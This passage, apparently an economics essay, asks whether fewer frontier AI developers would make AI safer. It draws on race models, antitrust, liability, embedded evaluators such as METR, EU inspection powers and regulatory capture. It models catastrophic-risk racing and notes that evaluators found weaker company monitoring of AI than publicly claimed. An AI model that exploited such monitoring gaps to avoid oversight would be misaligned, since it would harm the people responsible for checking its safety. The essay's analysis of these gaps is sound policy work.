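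Fear of catastrophe can also lead managers to keep racing. Anthropic argues in its policy that a responsible developer that stops alone makes the world less safe, because it leaves the field to careless ones. A manager who sincerely believes this will keep racing, as will one who wants to get rich, and their companies will publish the same policy. The two managers would behave differently only if they had no rivals.

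### Every one of these companies was in a race

The studies of antitakeover laws could compare protected managers with unprotected ones in the same year, but no similar comparison is available for AI companies. OpenAI refused chips to its Superalignment team while it was competing for customers and computing power, and the developers weakened their pledges while their rivals were close behind. Pressure to move fast could explain each failure, and it also makes each success more impressive.

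According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its seven co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the vote on most questions, which protects them from ordinary shareholders. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion. But Anthropic is not a sheltered monopolist, because it still has to compete with OpenAI. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz calls disappointing for the company and links partly to the strength of a competing model.

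Testing the effect of shelter from pressure would require a case where the pressure changed while the race and the private return to safety stayed the same. Anthropic's policy covers a case close to this. If the company has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lasts as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

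This promise rests on the claim that rents would pay for safety, and it comes from a company that might one day earn them. A manager who was sheltered from competition and wanted a quiet life would find the strong argument exhausting to produce and the lead easy to doubt. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the condition applies and will have to use its judgement. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can also propose changing the promise before the company has to keep it, subject to the board's approval.

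## Models of an AI industry with fewer developers

Nobody has yet held the kind of lead that would test Anthropic's promise. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week. He saw no concentration problem "right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Economists have begun to model an industry with fewer developers, mostly by working out how fast the remaining ones would race. These models would have to be extended to predict what managers would do under less competitive pressure.

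### Few developers, but little shelter so far

Baasch's count matches the White House accord of September 2026. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Five of the six, all but Nvidia, develop leading models. Gan's calculations assume three companies at the frontier. The number of frontier companies depends on how far behind the leader a company can fall and still count as one.

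High upfront costs keep the number of AI developers small. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) identifies computing power, data and talent as the key inputs, and a developer pays for much of these before it has sold anything. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train. That is $20 per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $200 for one with 10 million, so the larger company can charge less or spend more on its next model.

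Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found fierce competition among the leaders. Once a company has paid for training, each extra customer is valuable, so even two or three companies have reason to compete for them. But weekly changes at the top of a benchmark are weak evidence of such competition. A bank that has built its software around one model won't switch just because another scored two points higher, and market power depends on whether customers like that bank leave when prices rise.

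American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl index, the measure Giroud and Mueller used, is above 0.18. Five equal developers would give 0.20, and two would give 0.50. The industry Baasch praised would therefore already exceed the threshold if customers had no other suppliers. Smaller developers and free models lower the figure, and unequal shares raise it.

ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025), based on testimony to Congress, defended the industry as "dynamically competitive" and argued that heavy antitrust enforcement was premature. On this view, today's market shares are a poor guide to who will lead next year.

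People who think the industry is already too concentrated can cite the events of September 2026. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind each publicly agreed that day. Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement. If this was an understanding, fifty companies could hardly have reached it in a day. Companies that compete for customers every week can still be few enough to agree on how fast to develop AI.

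### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a University of Chicago working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, models a race between companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, resources spent on speed raise a company's chance of reaching AGI first. Resources spent on safety make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, but delay its arrival.

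When one company moves resources from safety to speed, it takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, while everyone shares the added danger. A company with more rivals has more to gain this way, so dividing the same resources among more companies makes the race riskier.

The model also has a critical number of companies, below which each company can expect to gain from AGI and above which each can expect to lose. Even above that number, all of them keep racing "because other firms are racing", as Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026). A catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part.

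Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe costs every company 150, and all companies are equally likely to win. With two companies and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150, a gain of 10. With five companies and a 40 per cent risk, each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 150, a loss of 48. If one of the five drops out and the risk falls only to 38 per cent, that company expects a loss of 57, so it stays in because it expects to lose less that way.

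Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer companies than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. A company that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, which plausibly leads it to spend more of the new money on safety.

This is a precise form of the claim that rents would pay for safety. It holds if there are few enough companies and they spend money to protect their own prize. Nobody knows the critical number of companies for the real industry, and five might be above or below it.

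The paper also considers other remedies. A cautious public project could draw private developers into a slower race, and a company that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its rivals to slow down as well. Gan's model gives some figures for how much the rivals would slow.

### What each rival adds to the pace

Gan follows developers from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Moving slowly leaves more time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the future profits of all of them.

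A developer in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

*N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profit. *κ* is how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds of winning the main commercial prize, and *π* is that prize as a share of the industry's total potential earnings. The first term rises with *N* because each developer counts only the share of the danger it causes that falls on itself. The second term rises with *N* because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from.

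With Gan's figures, three racing developers accept a month's delay only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73 per cent. If a common rule set the same pace for all three, a cut to 74.9 per cent would be enough. The table shows the outcomes, and its second column gives the danger as a sum of monthly risks.

| Developers | Smallest cut in danger worth a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
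|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number under a common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two, racing | 5.0 points | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5 points | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Reducing the number of developers from five to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points but leaves it nine times as high as under a common rule. The strongest argument for a monopoly in these models is that a single developer would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule, because the second term of the formula would disappear and the first would shrink to *r*.

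Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used as a worked example, and chose *κ* so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. When Gan started from a risk of 25 per cent instead, a common rule lowered it to 3.8 per cent. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Halving the advantage of a head start, with three developers still racing, reduces the risk to 49 per cent, slightly lower than removing one developer does. Policies that let customers switch easily to a later model might therefore reduce the risk as much as a merger would.

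Restraint by one company reduces risk less than the Chicago paper's remark about commitments might suggest. In Gan's model with three developers, when one slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring.

Two developers do not have to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose danger depends on how far their technology has advanced past a safe level, which rises steadily. In one equilibrium, firms with equally advanced technology both pause when they are slightly past the safe level but race when they are far past it. Each further step past the safe level adds less risk in this model than the one before, so firms that are already far past it gain less by stopping. Racing can remain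 an equilibrium even if safety improves almost as fast as the firms can move.

### Safety and the companies that buy the models

Tsoy studies more ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains over a fee with each business that uses its model, such as a travel agency. Each business can add its own training before competing with the others for customers. Tsoy assumes that more training makes mistakes rarer, but that each extra batch of data helps less than the last.

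Competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In an example that uses Tsoy's equations with invented costs and leaves out the developer's fee, two agencies each earn $460,000. If one spends $250,000 on training that reduces its costs, its earnings before that expense rise to $750,000, and the other's fall to $360,000 as customers move. The second agency then does better to buy the same training. Both then earn $625,000, or $375,000 once they have paid for it. This is less than they earned at the start, but their customers get a safer service.

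The developer, by contrast, may invest too little, because it recovers only what it can bargain for. Tsoy first assumes that only the businesses suffer from the AI model's mistakes, then finds a similar pattern when the developer is also liable. In Tsoy's analysis, a legal minimum for safety makes the AI safer, but a strict minimum reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

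This pressure for safety would weaken if fewer businesses used AI, but it might not if there were fewer developers. A sole developer selling to many competing banks would still have customers who wanted reliable models, though they could not switch to another developer. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise predicts that commercial incentives will influence how reliable and controllable AI systems are.

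Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which limits how far the result extends. An agency's customers notice bad advice and can leave, but they would not notice weak protection of the model's weights.

### Five developers become two, with managers included

The companies in Gan's and Tsoy's models maximise their own payoff, as do those in the Chicago paper. Gan also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety at 5 per cent. None of these models includes a manager whose interests differ from the company's, such as one who wants to avoid an argument with a star engineer or one who likes being thanked for founding an institute.

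In the mixed version of the illustrative model from the theory section, where engineering takes both money and effort, a manager does (*pb* + *m*)/(1 + *p*) units of engineering and *r* + *a*/*p* units of visible spending.

Let pressure (*p*) be 1 with five developers and 0.5 with two, because a single rival still exerts some pressure. The private return to engineering (*b*) is 1 where safety is profitable and −0.4 where it loses money. Managers who care about real safety have an *m* of 0.5, and the others have an *m* of 0. All managers enjoy some esteem, so their taste for visible causes (*a*) is 0.2. The return to visibility (*r*, not Gan's discount rate) is 0.5. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

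A developer with fewer rivals also loses less from delay, as in Gan's model, and engineering causes delay. The fourth column adds 0.2 to the private return to account for this.

| Case | Engineering with five developers | Engineering with two | With two, and cheaper delay | Visible commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pays, managers care | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 | Rise from 0.7 to 0.9, and nearly all the work behind them continues |
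| Safety pays, managers do not care | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 | Rise from 0.7 to 0.9 while the work behind them shrinks |
| Safety loses money, managers care | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.27 | Rise from 0.7 to 0.9, with more work behind them |
| Safety loses money, managers do not care | 0 | 0 | 0 | Rise from 0.7 to 0.9, with nothing behind them |

Engineering increases only where it loses money and managers care about safety. In the second row, the reduction in haste offsets less than half of the engineering lost to slack. The private return would have to rise from 1 to 1.5 for these managers to do as much engineering as they did with four rivals.

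Visible commitments rise by the same amount in every row because they depend on the managers' taste for esteem, which the model holds constant. This is the less reliable prediction, because a developer with one rival left has less need to look more responsible than its competition. If that lowered *r* from 0.5 to 0.3, visible spending would stay at 0.7.

A company can fall in more than one row, because the private return differs from task to task. A company with conscientious managers would be in the first row for basic security and in the third for research into remote dangers.

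The model does not count the extra money that two surviving developers would earn. In the Chicago paper, when the number of companies is below the critical number, they spend extra resources partly on safety because they want to keep their prize. Managers who bear only half of the company's losses have half the incentive to protect the prize. Without that incentive, managers tend to spend the extra money on what they like, which is more engineering only in the third row.

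### Making neglect expensive

Liability raises the private return to safety by charging the company for harm it does to others. Suppose a new law adds 0.8 to that return in the last row of the table, turning a loss of 0.4 into a gain of 0.4. With five developers, the indifferent managers go from doing no engineering to doing 0.20 units. With two developers, they do only 0.13 units, because sheltered managers are less affected by the company's losses, including its legal bills.

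A penalty of half that size on the managers would have the same effect on the sheltered company. This is one reason to hold executives personally accountable, as the Delaware ruling did. Workplace injuries fell after that ruling. But personal penalties can also make executives avoid putting things in writing, which a safety team needs people to do.

Some theorists want liability to stop the AI race as well as the neglect of safety. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) treats the race between the United States and China as a puzzle about options to invest. Investors who can wait usually do so when an outcome is very uncertain, yet both countries are speeding up. Tan proposes private liability to deter the deployment of unsafe systems.

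However, a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If a company worth $500 billion does $5 trillion of harm, it can pay for at most a tenth of it, and its managers have no financial reason to worry about the rest. Every developer in Gan's model already loses everything in a catastrophe and races anyway, so the threat of damages afterwards adds no deterrent.

Rents make liability a stronger deterrent, because a rich company can pay larger damages and has more to lose. This is an advantage of having a few profitable developers instead of many fragile ones. It applies to accidents that cause billions in damage, such as fraud committed with a stolen model, if the victims can prove where the model came from. For larger disasters, penalties have to come earlier, for missing safeguards instead of for the harm itself, so someone has to check whether the safeguards are in place.

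### Making effort visible

Inspection lets managers get credit for work that outsiders could not previously see, so their desire for esteem can motivate safety work. Suppose inspectors made engineering as visible as a pledge, so that each unit earned the same goodwill and esteem as a unit of visible spending. In the last row of the table, the two remaining developers would then do 0.17 units instead of none. If inspectors could verify only half of the engineering, the figure would drop to 0.02, so a superficial audit might change almost nothing.

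The White House accord calls for controls and audits, but Gan points out that it sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. Diligent managers would get credit only from their own board.

The two leading American start-ups have gone further. Anthropic has let in six METR staff, and *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

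Evaluators who work inside a company can learn things that scorecards can't show, such as who read last week's alerts, what happened next, and whether an engineer who left in March still had access in May. METR's earlier reviews found weaker monitoring than the public evidence suggested, which shows that outsiders with access find such gaps.

But a bank examiner can legally demand answers, whereas METR needs a company's invitation. It can publish its criticisms but can't order anyone to fix anything. Managers who invite evaluators are probably more diligent than average, so a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss the companies that need it. The evaluators also rely on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a month earlier, in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR, can't have made that easier, whatever the truth of the case.

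Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access...*, 2026). For Anthropic, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $1 billion at the rate of its sales in the first half of 2026.

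In the earlier example of Anthropic's training delay, each month of waiting cost roughly $270 million. If a $1 billion fine were certain, it would outweigh more than three months of waiting, but a one-in-four chance of that fine has an expected cost of $250 million, less than one month of waiting costs. Exclusion from the European market would be a much larger loss. The Commission's power to test a model is also better suited to finding out what the model does than whether anyone reads the access logs.

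The two kinds of inspection would be more useful together, because embedded evaluators know where to look and a regulator can require companies to answer. The evaluators now work mostly in American offices at the companies' invitation, while the regulator with the strongest powers is in Brussels.

### Safety work among rivals

Developers could also do some of the laborious safety work together. They could agree on what counts as a security breach, share reports of attacks and pay for common tests. Common definitions would let inspectors compare AI companies as they already compare nuclear reactors.

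Agreeing on a pace is much more contentious. In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a disagreement between Amodei and Altman over the law. Amodei holds that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, while Altman says OpenAI would not wait for one. The subscribers' complaint relies heavily on such public statements. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint.

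AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. According to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the government has described the request as an attempt to keep competitors out of a profitable business. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a legal article, argues that the danger of the race is a reason to help developers cooperate, and proposes both legislation and guidance from regulators.

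Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

Another expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low-priced engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. An agreement among AI developers not to race because racing is unsafe looks uncomfortably similar.

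Joint standards carry less antitrust risk. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standards work by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. He suggests treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. The signatories of the White House accord already plan to meet regularly to set safety standards.

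An agreement on the pace of development would affect managers much as a merger would. It would reduce the pressure to rush, but also some of the pressure that makes managers do profitable safety work. In the table, the companies that signed would move towards the columns for two developers, even if all five survived. Common definitions and shared tests carry little of this risk, because companies still have to compete on how well they follow them.

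If companies agree on a pace, each will want to know that the others are keeping to it. A company that secretly moved ahead would be more likely to win, and Gan reports from related work that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In Gan's model, this problem would go away if every developer published its discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. The model leaves out that foreign rivals would get the discoveries too.

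### One inspector and two companies

A small industry is easier to inspect. Few people know enough about frontier models to examine a developer's monitoring. If a government could hire 30 of them, it could station six at each of five companies or 15 at each of two. With fewer companies, fewer outsiders would need to see secrets that a thief could use. A regulator could get to know two security departments the way resident inspectors get to know a nuclear plant. Two well-funded companies also could not use a lack of money as an excuse for neglecting the work.

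The inspector would also have fewer developers to compare, just as a board would have fewer competitors to learn from. With only two developers, the inspector might not be able to tell which one is careless if they differ, and both might be careless if they are similar.

The larger worry is capture, where an inspection agency starts to serve the companies it inspects. This can happen without bribery. Inspectors hoping for a better-paid job in the industry would have only two likely employers, and a government that used both companies' models would be reluctant to quarrel with either.

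Lobbying also becomes easier. Suppose a campaign for weaker rules costs $30 million and would save the whole industry $100 million. With five equal companies, each would save $20 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone. Either of two equal companies would, because it would save $50 million.

Companies' support for a rule doesn't settle whether they have captured the people who wrote it. When President Trump issued an order on frontier AI in June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised it, according to Fortune (2026). They may have thought it was weak, but Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies in a dangerous race can sincerely want common rules, because rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In Gan's model, a rule that binds all developers would increase their profits and also benefit everyone else.

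An inspector's strongest threat is to close a company down. Managers would find that threat less believable with two developers than with five, because closing one of two would give the other a monopoly. Fines on executives and orders to delay a particular model would remain believable, because the government could carry them out without closing half the industry.
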